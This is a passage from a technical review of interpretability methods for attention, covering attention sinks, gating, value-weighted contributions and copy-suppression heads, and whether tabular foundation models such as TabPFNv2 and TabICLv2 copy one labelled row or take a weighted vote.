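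It is better to measure every layer at the answer position and use half of the datasets to find the first layer where a vote tracks the output. The other half can then show whether that layer is also sharp. If an earlier layer is sharper, it may be preparing the items rather than reading out an answer, as the middle-layer heads do in Gao and Gao's language models. If the vote doesn't track the output at any layer, the model probably uses another kind of readout, and there is no reason to single out its sharpest layer.

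## Ruling out sharp attention that retrieves nothing

A search over layers can find a head whose attention is sharp at the right depth but which retrieves nothing. The head may attend mostly to a token that carries no information, or to the token just before the query. The attended item may have a value vector too small to affect the output, or its position may hold information from many other items. A head can even attend to one relevant item and make that item's label less likely.

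### Attention sinks

A head that finds no match for its query usually puts its weight on an attention sink, a term Xiao and colleagues coined in 2023. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the sink in almost every trained transformer is the first position, which normally holds a marker that begins every text.

Sinks are common. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined three Llama 3.1 models and counted the heads that give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention weight on average. These made up 46% of heads in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

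Measured by entropy, a sink head looks like it retrieves a single item. If the first token has a weight of 0.95 and 999 other tokens share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.54 nats, or 1.7 effective items. Excluding the first token and renormalizing the other weights raises the effective number to 999.

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested whether sinks arise because softmax weights must sum to one. They trained small models in which each head had an extra learned key with a value fixed at zero. The share of heads with a sink on the first token (an average weight above 0.3) fell from 18% to zero, and the attention went to the extra key instead. In a one-billion-parameter model, they replaced the softmax with a function whose weights don't have to sum to one. The share of sink heads fell from 45% to 2%, and the model's prediction error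 rose only slightly.

The first token is a convenient place for unused attention weight because every later token can attend to it. It can attend only to itself, so its vector never depends on the rest of the text. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that an early MLP in Llama and Qwen models adds very large numbers to a few entries of the first token's vector. This happens for over 98% of the vocabulary. Before each attention step, the model rescales the vector to a standard length, which shrinks all the other entries to almost nothing. This makes the vector nearly the same for every text, so a head can learn queries that always match the first token's key. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vector is also much shorter than the others, so attending to it adds little to the output.

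However, checking for sinks means looking at the attention weights themselves, because large activations are not a reliable sign of them. When Sun and colleagues added a further normalisation step, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but the share of sinks barely changed. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) also concludes that different architectures produce sinks in different ways.

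### How a sink switches a head on and off

Let $s_0$ be the sink's score and $L=\ln\sum_{i\neq 0}e^{s_i}$ a combined score for all the other items. The weight left for those items is

$$1-a_0=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,s_0-L}} .$$

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that if the sink's value is close to zero, the head's output equals its output without the sink, multiplied by the share of attention on the other tokens. The sink therefore works as a gate that scales the head's output by a factor between 0 and 1.

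Suppose a sink has a score of 10 and 999 other items have scores of 0. The sink gets 0.957 of the weight, and the head passes on about 4% of the average of the other items' values. If one of those items matches the query and its score rises to 14, it gets 0.981 of the weight. The maximum weight is above 0.95 in both cases, but the head retrieves an item only in the second.

Barbero and colleagues found a head like this in the first layer of Gemma 7B. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the beginning marker otherwise. The marker has the shortest value vector, and the apostrophe has the longest.

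Averaging the sink weight over queries can hide such a lookup. If an item matches on one query in ten, the head in the example has a mean sink weight of 0.86, so a rule that discards heads with strong sinks would discard it. Researchers should therefore record the sink weight for each query.

After recording the attention sink's weight, researchers can remove the sink and rescale the other weights to see which items the head attends to most. Rescaling can make negligible weights look large, so they should report the original weights too.

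An average over queries should count each rescaled max weight in proportion to the attention left after removing the sink. In the example, the unweighted mean is 0.10 because the remaining attention is diffuse for nine queries in ten. Weighting raises the mean to 0.72, because most of what the head passes on comes from its occasional matches.

Removing the first token may not be enough. Sun and colleagues describe similar behaviour at full stops and newlines, and few-shot prompts often have a newline after every example. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, cites a rule that flags tokens whose total received attention far exceeds the average, for example by a factor of 1,000. At that threshold, no token in a prompt of under 1,000 tokens can qualify, because the average token receives a total of 1 and no token can receive more than 1 from each query position.

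Another check is to run the model on random tokens, since a head that is just as sharp on them is probably not responding to the content. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Gu and colleagues found sinks in 99% of heads on natural text and 91% on random tokens. In a table, where row order has no meaning, the warning sign is one labelled row that gets the most weight for nearly every new row.

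A first token that receives high attention may still carry information. The survey defines a sink as a token that receives high attention despite carrying little information, but *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent argument that sinks in models for images and text carry global information that affects the output. Measuring the value vector, as described below, helps distinguish these cases.

### Why training produces concentrated attention

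Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit mixing. Each attention layer blends information between positions, and too much blending makes the positions hard to tell apart. They changed single words in prompts for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The change altered other positions' vectors much more when they removed the beginning marker.

Sun and colleagues instead link sinks to short-range prediction, where a head benefits from ignoring distant text. When they left at least the first thousand or so positions out of the training objective, the share of sinks fell from 46% to between 1% and 13%. They also found roughly the same share of sinks in larger models across maximum text lengths from 256 to 4,096 tokens, which is hard to reconcile with Barbero and colleagues' finding that small models had more sinks when trained on longer texts.

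Concentration may also arise without any such benefit. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, analyse a simplified head whose scores and values both change during training. The score of item $i$ changes at a rate proportional to

$$a_i\,(u_i-\bar u),\qquad \bar u=\sum_j a_j u_j ,$$

where $u_i$ measures how much the item's value helps to produce the right answer. An item with a better-than-average value gains weight, and a higher weight makes its value improve faster, so small initial differences grow. For the logistic loss, a standard objective for classification, they prove that all the weight ends up on one item, even though equal weights could solve the task just as well. For squared error, the concentration is only partial because the gradient fades sooner.

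They then trained small transformers on sequences in which any single token was enough to identify the class. In a model with one layer and one head, changing one token could easily reverse the prediction. The head depended on one item, but that item was no more relevant than the others. Sharp attention therefore does not imply that the task required finding one particular item.

### Heads that follow position

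Position affects attention scores directly in most language models. Some designs add a term to each score that depends only on the distance between the two tokens, and others rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. If a head's score for the previous token is 7 higher than for every other token, whatever the content, that token gets 0.92 of the attention weight among 100 tokens.

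An attention sink can mask positional attention. Sun and colleagues observed that, apart from the sink, sink heads attend mostly to nearby tokens, so removing the sink and rescaling the remaining weights may reveal a sharp pattern that reflects only which tokens are nearby.

This error is easy to make with few-shot prompts, because the last example is also the closest to the query. A head that attends mostly to recent text will seem to have retrieved that example. Researchers can check by running the same examples in several random orders. A head that follows content will keep attending to the same example wherever it appears. With 12 examples, a purely positional head would attend to any given example in only about one order in 12, because it keeps attending to the same place in the prompt.

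The agreement may be imperfect even for a head that follows content, because reordering changes which examples come before each position and therefore what earlier layers can write there.

### Weighting items by what they contribute

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, propose measuring each item's contribution by the length of the vector it adds to the head's output:

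$$c_i=\lVert a_i\,f(x_i)\rVert=a_i\,\lVert f(x_i)\rVert ,$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the item's vector after both the value and output matrices. In the following example, the item with the most attention contributes the least.

| Item | Attention weight | Transformed value | Length of contribution | Share of total length | Contribution along the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | (0.1, 0) | 0.07 | 9% | 0.04 |
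| 2 | 0.20 | (0, 2) | 0.40 | 52% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.10 | (0, −3) | 0.30 | 39% | −0.25 |

Length alone is also misleading because items 2 and 3 point in opposite directions. The head's output is (0.07, 0.10), and item 3 points away from it. *Contribution Weights* therefore also accounts for how well each value vector aligns with the output. It finds that, with the first token excluded, the resulting average distribution in LLaMA models is more concentrated than that of the attention weights. Correcting for value vectors can therefore reveal sharp retrieval as well as rule it out.

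Kobayashi and colleagues applied their measure to BERT, an earlier language model that marks the end of each passage with a separator token. Across 992 sequences from Wikipedia, separators and punctuation had large attention weights but generally small contributions. The rank correlation between a separator's weight and the length of its transformed vector was −0.69, so the vector tended to be shortest in the heads that attended to the separator most. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was −0.06.

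Very sharp attention to an ordinary item is hard to overturn in this way. If the top item has a weight of 0.925, the other items' vectors must average more than 12 times the length of its vector before their combined contributions exceed its own. In BERT's most variable head, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest, so a reversal would require nearly the largest difference in length found there. A moderate top weight of 0.6 is much easier to overturn, because the other vectors need to average only 1.5 times the length of the top item's vector.

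### Positions that hold information from many items

By a late layer, the vector at a position may contain little information about the token originally there. *Value Residual Learning* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which token vectors become more alike with depth, as information about the whole sequence displaces information about individual tokens.

A late head can attend to a single position and still receive information from several tokens. Suppose the head puts all its weight on one position, and earlier layers have mixed that position's vector so that half comes from its own token and half comes equally from nine others. The head's attention entropy is zero. But tracing the information back to the original tokens gives one share of 0.5 and nine of about 0.056, which has the same entropy as six equally weighted tokens.

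Zhou and colleagues also built models without this ambiguity. In SVFormer, every layer uses the first layer's value vectors, which depend only on the original token at each position. Attention to one position therefore reads one token, although mixing in earlier layers still influences which position is chosen. SVFormer needs 12.2% more parameters than an ordinary transformer to reach the same prediction error. But in a small eight-layer model, using first-layer values only in the last three layers reduced the error. Late layers evidently benefit from information about the original tokens that their usual value vectors do not fully preserve.

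For an ordinary model, one can replace the context items one at a time and measure how much the value vector at the attended position changes. If only replacing the item at that position has a large effect, the vector mostly carries information from that item. If replacing any example of the same class has a similar effect, the vector probably carries a summary of the class.

In a language model, a position cannot contain information about later text, so the order of the prompt provides some control. For instance, only the label of the last example could hold a summary of all the examples. TabPFNv2 lacks this restriction because its labelled rows attend to one another. Nine layers of mixing come before the layer with sharp attention, so a single attended row could hold information from much of the table.

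### Heads that lower an item's probability

A head can pass all of the checks above and still make the model less likely to output the item it attends to. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes such a head in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict a repeat of "love". The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

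The suppression comes from the head's weights. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would do if it attended to a position that held information about just one token. For 85% of the vocabulary, that token was among the ten whose logits fell the most. On real text, where positions hold mixed information, the same was true in 78% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token. An edited version of the head that could only suppress copying reproduced 77% of the original's effect on the model's predictions.

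The head attends to "love" because the model already predicts that word, so its attention follows from a candidate answer rather than producing one. Some heads also lower the last label's score in Gao and Gao's few-shot prompts, which is another reason to check whether a head raises or lowers a token's score.

The remedy is to keep the sign of each contribution. If $w_y$ is the vector in the final matrix that produces the logit of label $y$, item $i$ directly adds about

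$$a_i\; w_y\cdot f(x_i)$$

to that logit, apart from the final normalisation. A head that copies has a positive value for the attended item's own label, and one that suppresses copying has a negative value. This calculation covers only the direct path to the output. That is adequate for the head in GPT-2, most of whose effect takes this path, but not for a head that works mainly through later layers.

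### Models with gates or learned sinks

Some models from 2025 and 2026 have a built-in way to switch a head off, which reduces the need for an attention sink. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply each head's output by a gate computed from the vector at the query position. In a 15-billion-parameter model, this reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, and from 83% to 4% in the layer with the strongest sink.

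The gate removes most sinks only if it responds to the current input and differs between heads. In tests by Sun and colleagues, a separate gate for each head cut the share of sinks from 46.0% to 6.4%, while one gate shared by all heads cut it only to 31.2%. Gates that did not depend on the input left it above 40%.

Gating removes misleading sharp attention to sinks but introduces another false sign of retrieval. A gated head can attend to a relevant item with a weight of 0.95 while its gate is at 0.05, so it passes on less than a twentieth of the item's value. The attention distribution doesn't show that the head is mostly off, as a high sink weight would in an ordinary model, so researchers also have to record the gate and multiply each item's contribution by it. They should compare a head's gate across queries, since training can offset a low gate with longer value vectors.

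A learned sink term in the softmax is easier to interpret, because the amount by which the real items' weights sum to less than 1 shows how far the head is switched off. The gate formula above still applies, with the learned term in place of $s_0$.

These designs also complicate comparisons between generations of models. Removing sinks can lower the average maximum attention weight even if retrieval has not changed. Yet Qiu and colleagues report that gating strengthened the final layer's tendency to attend to individual tokens, the pattern expected from a single-item readout.

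### Retrieval spread over many heads

Strict checks can lead to the opposite error of missing retrieval because no single head is very sharp. For example, a layer might attend to 100 labelled items in ten equal classes, with every head putting 0.3 of its weight on the same item and spreading the rest evenly. The entropy is 3.83 nats, equivalent to 46 items. In an attention-weighted vote, that item's class gets 0.36 and every other class gets 0.07. Relabelling that item changes the winner, while relabelling any other item shifts the totals by only 0.007, which is too little to change it. The answer therefore depends on one item even though the max weight is far below one half.

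Real models appear to spread copying over many heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes language models given additional training to make their attention sparse. Accounting for 90% of their behaviour on a copying task took substantially fewer heads than in the original models. This evidence is indirect, because the additional training may also have changed how the models copy. As Varre and colleagues added heads and layers in their experiments, changing one token gradually stopped reversing the prediction, because different heads concentrated on different tokens.

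Averaging attention over heads is a poor way to measure sharpness, but it can help find an item that several heads attend to. Suppose each of 12 heads puts 0.3 of its weight on the matching item and 0.35 on a distractor that differs from head to head. The matching item is not the top item for any head, but it has 0.3 of the weight in the averaged distribution, while each distractor has about 0.03.

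## Comparing the model's answers with nearest-neighbour, voting and class-average rules

Once researchers know that a late layer attends to relevant rows, they can compare the model's answers with those of a simple rule. Such a rule, called a surrogate, may reproduce the answers without describing how the model computes them. Biloš and colleagues compared several surrogates with TabPFNv2, Mitra and TabICLv2. A vote came closest for TabPFNv2 and Mitra, while class averages and nearest neighbours both came close for TabICLv2. None of these matches shows that a model copies a single row.

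### The rules

| Rule | Probability of class $c$ | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Top item | 1 if $y_{i^*}=c$ and 0 otherwise, with $i^*=\arg\max_i a_i$ | Where the largest weight falls |
| Attention-weighted vote | $\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_i a_i^{(h)}\,\mathbf{1}[y_i=c]$ | All the weights in $H$ heads |
| $k$ nearest neighbours | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in N_k}\mathbf{1}[y_i=c]$ | Distances to the labelled rows |
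| Class averages (prototypes) | $e^{-d(z,\mu_c)}\big/\sum_{c'}e^{-d(z,\mu_{c'})}$ | Distances to the class averages |

Here $N_k$ is the set of $k$ labelled rows nearest the query, $z$ is the query's internal vector, $\mu_c$ is the average internal vector of the labelled rows in class $c$, and $d$ is a distance.

Neighbour rules do not use attention, so their results depend on the choice of distance. An input-space distance compares rows by their column values, while a representation-space distance compares the model's vectors for those rows at a chosen layer. A soft neighbour rule gives every labelled row a weight proportional to $e^{-d/\theta}$, where $d$ is the row's distance from the query and the temperature $\theta$ is fitted to data. Biloš and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to each model's vectors to test how well a linear rule could predict the class from them.

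The main comparison leaves out the top-item rule, although that rule most directly expresses the idea that the model reads out a single item. Testing it would require only the label of the row with the largest attention weight in each head.

### Four tests of faithfulness

Biloš and colleagues call a rule faithful if it passes four tests on their 49 classification tables:

1. The rule's probabilities have a mean correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
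2. Its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's.
3. Its labels agree with the model's at a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8.
4. It still matches the model after an intervention that preserves only the components the rule names.

Agreement needs to be tested separately from accuracy, because two equally accurate rules can give different answers. For example, two rules that are each right on 80% of queries may agree on only 60%.

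Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two sets of labels were unrelated. The correction is large when one class dominates. In a benchmark table called pc1, 93% of the rows belong to one class. Two unrelated rules that each choose that class 93% of the time agree on 87% of queries, for a kappa of 0. The same 87% agreement on ten equally common classes gives a kappa of 0.86. Raw agreement therefore needs a majority-class baseline beside it. Always choosing the most common class is right 50% of the time on average over the 49 tables, 68% on those with two classes and 29% on those with four or more.

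Correlations can mislead in the same way. On a table called Is-this-a-good-customer, where 88% of rows share a class, the vote's probabilities correlate with TabPFNv2's at 0.976. But this is only 1.46 standard deviations above the average for randomly rearranged rows, so chance could plausibly produce it. On a table of car ratings, the correlation is lower, at 0.913, but it is 13.5 standard deviations above that average, which makes it much better evidence that the attention weights match the right labels.

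The fourth test is stricter as written than as applied. For the vote, it would require flattening attention everywhere except layer 9 and checking that the vote still matched the model's answers. The intervention that Biloš and colleagues cite for TabPFNv2 flattens layer 9 instead, which tests whether the model needs that layer's attention pattern but not whether the pattern is sufficient.

### A vote that comes close in TabPFNv2 and Mitra

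| Model | Own accuracy | Vote | Five nearest neighbours | Class averages | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 0.854 | 0.804 | 0.547 | 0.523 | 0.617 |
| Mitra | 0.860 | 0.815 | 0.789 | 0.769 | 0.776 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.864 | 0.470 | 0.856 | 0.854 | 0.859 |

The vote uses layer 9 in TabPFNv2 and Mitra. In TabICLv2, it uses the sharpest layer for each table. The other rules use the final layer's vectors, except in Mitra, where they use layer 9.

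For both TabPFNv2 and Mitra, the vote has a mean correlation of 0.89 with the model's probabilities, so it passes the first test. Its accuracy is 5.0 points below TabPFNv2's and 4.5 points below Mitra's, so on average it fails the second test for both. Biloš and colleagues acknowledge the failure for Mitra but call the vote faithful for TabPFNv2, where the gap is larger, partly because it passes on 40 of the 49 tables. The gap on those 40 is at most 3 points, so the gap on the other nine must average about 14 points or more. The vote therefore describes TabPFNv2 well on most tables but poorly on a few.

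The vote matches the model less closely as the number of classes grows. The mean correlation is 0.93 with two classes, 0.88 with three to eight and 0.80 with ten. Biloš and colleagues suggest that MLPs from layer 9 onwards add what the vote doesn't capture. Dominant classes may also explain part of the trend, because they raise the correlation and are more common in tables with few classes. In one eight-class table, 85% of the rows belong to a single class and the correlation is 0.974. The match can also be poor with few classes. On a two-class table of steel-plate faults with 1,000 labelled rows, the vote and TabPFNv2 chose the same label for only 73% of queries.

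The vote's confidence matches its accuracy much less closely than TabPFNv2's does. Expected calibration error, which groups predictions by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, is 0.043 for TabPFNv2 and 0.201 for its vote. A rule that is right 80.4% of the time can overstate its accuracy by at most 19.6 points, so overconfidence alone cannot explain an error of 20.1 points, and the vote must be underconfident on some queries. Later layers may turn the vote's totals into more accurate probabilities, as the second softmax in Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh's construction could.

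The combined vote also hides disagreement among the six heads. Biloš and colleagues calculated each head's vote separately on ten tables:

| Table | Head 0 | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Head 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 0.990 | 0.843 | 0.968 | 0.987 | −0.085 | 0.968 |
| Diabetes | 0.977 | 0.592 | 0.735 | 0.975 | −0.400 | 0.973 |
| Liver patients | 0.982 | 0.754 | 0.413 | 0.988 | −0.624 | 0.805 |
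| Handwritten digits | 0.818 | 0.403 | 0.526 | 0.750 | 0.052 | 0.642 |

In the two-class diabetes and liver tables, a negative correlation means that head 4 tends to give more weight to a class when the model assigns it a lower probability. The head may still help the model, since its value and output matrices could turn attention to one class into evidence for the other. The vote formula cannot represent this because it counts attention to a row as a vote for that row's label. On the diabetes table, the combined vote still correlates with the model's probabilities at 0.983, so a high overall correlation does not imply that every head votes for the model's answer.

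Label agreement is weak evidence that the vote describes TabPFNv2 in particular, because accurate classifiers agree on easy queries however they work. The vote chooses the same label as TabPFNv2 on 87.4% of queries, but it also matches TabICLv2 on 86.2%. TabICLv2 has no sharp attention at any layer, yet it matches TabPFNv2 on 93.4% of queries, more than TabPFNv2's own vote does. The abrupt rise at layer 9 in the vote's correlation with TabPFNv2's probabilities is stronger evidence, because general agreement between good classifiers would not explain a jump at one layer.

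### Neighbours and learned similarity

Agreement between TabPFNv2 and neighbour rules depends on where the distances come from:

| Neighbour rule | Agreement with TabPFNv2 |
|---|---|
| Input space, 1 to 5 neighbours | 78–81% |
| Layer 9, 1 to 5 neighbours, in one table of results | 54–56% |
| Layer 9, 1 to 5 neighbours, in another table | about 77% |
| Final layer, 1 to 5 neighbours | 53–56% |
| Layer 9, soft neighbours with a fitted temperature | 84% |

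The two figures for layer 9 use the same straight-line distance, so they cannot both be right. The lower one may come from the wrong layer, because it is nearly identical to the result for the final layer, where a linear probe is much less accurate than at layer 9. Biloš and colleagues use this lower figure to argue that TabPFNv2 is not a nearest-neighbour classifier in its own representation. If the higher figure of 77% is right, neighbours at layer 9 match the model's answers almost as well as neighbours in input space do, though still less well than the vote, which matches 87%.

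Whichever figure is correct, the soft rule agrees with TabPFNv2 more often than the one-nearest-neighbour rule does, on 84% of queries compared with at most 77%. The soft rule becomes the one-nearest-neighbour rule as its temperature approaches zero, so its higher agreement must come from giving weight to additional rows. TabPFNv2's answers resemble an average over several similar rows more than a copy of the nearest one, at least when similarity is measured by distance in layer 9.

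The model's attention may measure similarity differently from distance in input space. In the linear fits by Biloš and colleagues, distance in input space explained on average only 22% of the variance in the layer-9 attention weights, while distance between layer-8 vectors explained 48%. Combining the layer-8 distance with three measures of similarity in input space raised the share to 60%. Neighbours in input space still give the model's answer about 80% of the time, even though distance there poorly predicts which rows the model attends to. Different rows of the same class lead to the same answer, so a neighbour rule can match that answer without identifying the rows the model used.

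### Class averages and neighbours in TabICLv2

The class-average rule comes within 1.0 point of TabICLv2's accuracy and gives the same label as the model on 92% of queries. The same ordering holds for two earlier versions, TabICL v1 and v1.1, where class averages stay within 2.4 points of the model and the vote falls behind by more than 20 points.

The vote's accuracy on TabICLv2 is 0.470, lower than always choosing the most common class would give. On a ten-class table of handwritten digits, the vote is right only 4.3% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. The attention evidently gives rows of the correct class slightly less weight than chance would. After correcting for distance, Biloš and colleagues found that TabICLv2's attention gives same-class rows significantly less weight than expected on 43 of the 49 tables, and more than expected on none.

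Copying the label of the nearest row in the final representation gives 85.5% accuracy and agrees with TabICLv2 on 93% of queries, slightly more often than the class-average rule does. If the rows of each class form a tight cluster, the nearest row and the nearest class average almost always belong to the same class. A single-item rule can therefore reproduce the answers of a model that doesn't attend sharply to any row, so a good match with nearest neighbours is not enough to infer single-item retrieval.

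Neither rule reproduces TabICLv2's probabilities well. Using class averages instead raises the calibration error from 0.042 to 0.463. The class-average rule is right 85% of the time, so most of this error must be underconfidence. The scale of the distances in its formula is arbitrary, and fitting a temperature could reduce the error without changing any predicted label. The five-nearest-neighbour rule can assign the correct class a probability of zero. This probably explains its very poor log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes.

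### Swapping readouts between models

Biloš and colleagues also used the accuracy table to test whether each model needs its own readout. Using class averages lowers TabPFNv2's accuracy by 33 points, and using a vote lowers TabICLv2's by 40. The 95% intervals for both losses are far from zero. They conclude that each model's internal vectors are suited to its own readout.

TabICLv2's attention contains little usable information about the class. The result for TabPFNv2 depends partly on the layer, because the swap uses the final vectors, and a linear probe for the class is also less accurate on those than on the vectors at layer 9. In Mitra, where every rule uses layer 9, the alternatives to the vote lose only 7 to 9 points. A fairer test for TabPFNv2 would also apply class averages at layer 9.

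Choosing a different layer for each table did not resolve this. It raised the accuracy of TabICLv2's vote from 0.470 to 0.601 but lowered the accuracy of TabPFNv2's class averages from 0.523 to 0.305. The drop is hard to explain, because searching for the most accurate layer should do at least roughly as well as always using the last one.

### Why labels cannot separate copying from voting

When an item's weight $w$ in a head is above 0.5, that item always determines the result of the head's weighted vote, so the top-item rule and the vote choose the same class. Comparing predicted labels therefore canndistinguish the two rules in this range, however large the benchmark is.

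Below 0.5, the rules can differ. Take a head with weights of 0.45, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15, where item 1 belongs to class A and items 2 and 3 belong to class B. The answer then depends on item 4:

| Class of item 4 | Top item | Vote totals | Winner of the vote | Majority of the top three items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A 0.60, B 0.40 | A | B |
| B | A | A 0.45, B 0.55 | B | B |
| C | A | A 0.45, B 0.40, C 0.15 | A | B |

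Changing item 4 from C to B changes the vote but not the copied answer, if the weights stay the same. An unweighted majority of the top three items gives B in all three cases. If the head's attention scores all double, the weights become about 0.66, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.07, and the vote gives A whatever the class of item 4.

If the top attention weight exceeds 0.5 on 95% of queries, the nearest-neighbour and weighted-voting rules give the same answer on those queries, so their overall agreement with the model can differ by at most 5 percentage points. A researcher should therefore compare the rules on the queries where they disagree and count how often the model's answer matches each rule's.

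Several heads can provide informative cases even if each one is very sharp. Suppose three heads each put 0.9 of their weight on a different item, with labels A, B and B. Within each head, the top item's label wins the vote, but the combined vote gives B at least 0.6, and no single item determines that result. In a layer with six heads, each with a top weight of 0.925, at least four must share the same top item for that item to have more than half of the averaged weight. The 0.5 argument therefore applies to TabPFNv2's combined vote only if most of its heads agree on a row, which the published averages do not establish.

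The model's probabilities are more informative than its labels, but they become less informative as attention sharpens. The top-item rule gives the top item's class a probability of 1, while the vote gives it at least $w$, the top item's attention weight, so the two differ by at most $1-w$. When $w$ is 0.925, that is at most 0.075, and later layers could easily change the probabilities by more. A more robust check is to compare queries whose top items have the same label. If the readout passes on only a copied label, the model's confidence should not depend on how the remaining weight is divided among the classes. If confidence falls as other classes gain weight, other items probably contribute to the answer.

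### When changing a label changes the weights

Relabelling a row other than the top one seems to offer a decisive test, because it should leave a copied answer unchanged. But this prediction assumes that the attention weights stay fixed. Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan (2026), in *The Standardization Trap*, tested that assumption in five public tabular models. Under a fixed-weight account, the prediction for a numerical target is

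$$\hat y=b+\sum_i a_i(x_*,X)\,\tilde y_i ,$$

where $\tilde y_i$ are the rescaled labels and the weights depend only on the query $x_*$ and the features $X$. The effect of a small change in label $i$ is then $a_i$, and changing label $j$ does not alter it.

Second derivatives with respect to the labels are zero if the weights are fixed, but testing for this can wrongly suggest that the weights change. The models' software first rescales the labels to a mean of zero and a fixed sum of squares $r^2$, so a network could contain an extra term $q(\|\tilde y\|^2-r^2)$ that is zero for every set of labels it receives. The term affects no prediction, but it adds $2q$ to the second derivative for each label.

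Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by considering only changes that preserve the labels' mean and, to a first approximation, their sum of squares. They then subtract the part of the curvature that is the same in every remaining direction, which is the only curvature a fixed-weight rule can produce. They also remove any pattern that could arise from transforming each label separately. Any remaining curvature means that one label changes the influence of another.

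They found such interactions in all five models and much weaker ones in copies with random weights. When they prevented labels from affecting the attention scores during differentiation, most of the measured interaction disappeared. The labels therefore help determine where the models attend. This is possible because earlier layers can mix label information into the vectors that later layers compare.

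This complicates the relabelling test. If relabelling row 2 changes the answer, the model may be counting row 2 in a vote, or relabelling may have moved the largest attention weight from row 1 to row 3, whose label the model then copies. The researcher therefore has to record the attention weights again after relabelling. Nguyen and colleagues measured small changes to numerical labels, so it remains unclear how much switching a class label would move attention.

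A designer can also build the vote into a model instead of inferring it afterwards. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replaced the final prediction layer with an explicit weighted average of the training labels. The weights come from a kernel or a nearest-neighbour rule, and their perplexity measures the effective number of rows that contribute. On 55 datasets, the model performed on par with existing tabular models. But as Nguyen and colleagues point out, the vectors that the kernel compares already depend on both features and labels. So although the final step is a true vote, the labels have already affected which rows count as similar in earlier layers.

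The weighted average is still a common way to think about newer models. *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* (2026) uses a single attention layer to explain how to make some training rows count more than others. The paper presents this single-layer account only as intuition, and it changes every attention head in every layer to apply the idea to TabPFN-3.5, a much later model than TabPFNv2.

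### Nearest-neighbour rules in language models

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) ran an early test for a nearest-neighbour readout in language models, measuring attention to an item chosen in advance. In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, they gave GPT-2 XL sequences of 100 labelled strings of zeros and ones. The first 20 labels were random, and each later string had the same label as the most similar earlier string. The team trained new input and output layers but left GPT-2 XL's own weights unchanged. The model learned to predict the later labels almost perfectly, while a model of the same size with random weights did little better than chance.

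To find the heads responsible, they gave each one a nearest-neighbour score:

$$\text{score}=\text{mean over } k \text{ of the weight on } y_j,\qquad j=\arg\max_{i<k}\frac{x_i\cdot x_k}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_k\|},$$

where the weight is the head's attention to the label $y_j$ as the model predicts the label of $x_k$. They averaged it over the last 40 strings in each of 100 sequences of 80 and called a head a nearest-neighbour head if its score exceeded 0.5. Repeated runs consistently turned up 8 to 10 such heads.

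Unlike the max weight, this score excludes attention sinks, because it counts only the weight on the label of the nearest string. But the threshold applies to an average, so a score just above 0.5 does not mean that the nearest item has most of the weight on most queries. If the average is $s$, the weight exceeds 0.5 in at least a share $2s-1$ of cases. This minimum is 60% for a score of 0.8 but only 2% for a score of 0.51.

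The heads also appeared in a task whose correct answer was always the nearest neighbour's label. On other tasks, transformers that Bhattamishra and colleagues trained from scratch did much better than the nearest-neighbour rule. When the label depended on whether several specific bits had the right values, the transformers were right every time, compared with 81% for the rule. The architecture can therefore follow the nearest-neighbour rule, but what it learns depends on the task.

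In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) compared ordinary few-shot answers from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat with two simple classifiers, nearest-neighbour and logistic regression, on six text classification tasks. For each test text, they gave the language model and both classifiers the same set of up to 30 similar training examples. They conclude that the language models resemble nearest neighbours slightly more than logistic regression.

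The difference is small and inconsistent. With ten examples, GPT-4o-mini's mean kappa over the six tasks is 0.49 with nearest neighbours and 0.48 with logistic regression. For Llama, kappa is higher with nearest neighbours than with logistic regression when there are ten examples (0.69 against 0.65), but lower when there are twenty (0.56 against 0.61). These figures use 50 test texts per task, so each kappa has a sampling error of around 0.1. The two classifiers also use different inputs, since logistic regression uses word frequencies and the neighbour search uses sentence vectors from another language model.

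A more basic problem is that the "nearest neighbours" classifier in this experiment takes a majority vote among the same examples that appear in the prompt. With ten examples, it counts all ten labels, and weighting them by similarity barely changed its accuracy. A language model that follows the most common label in its prompt would match this rule perfectly without finding the closest example. The result is therefore compatible with voting and gives no particular support to single-item retrieval.

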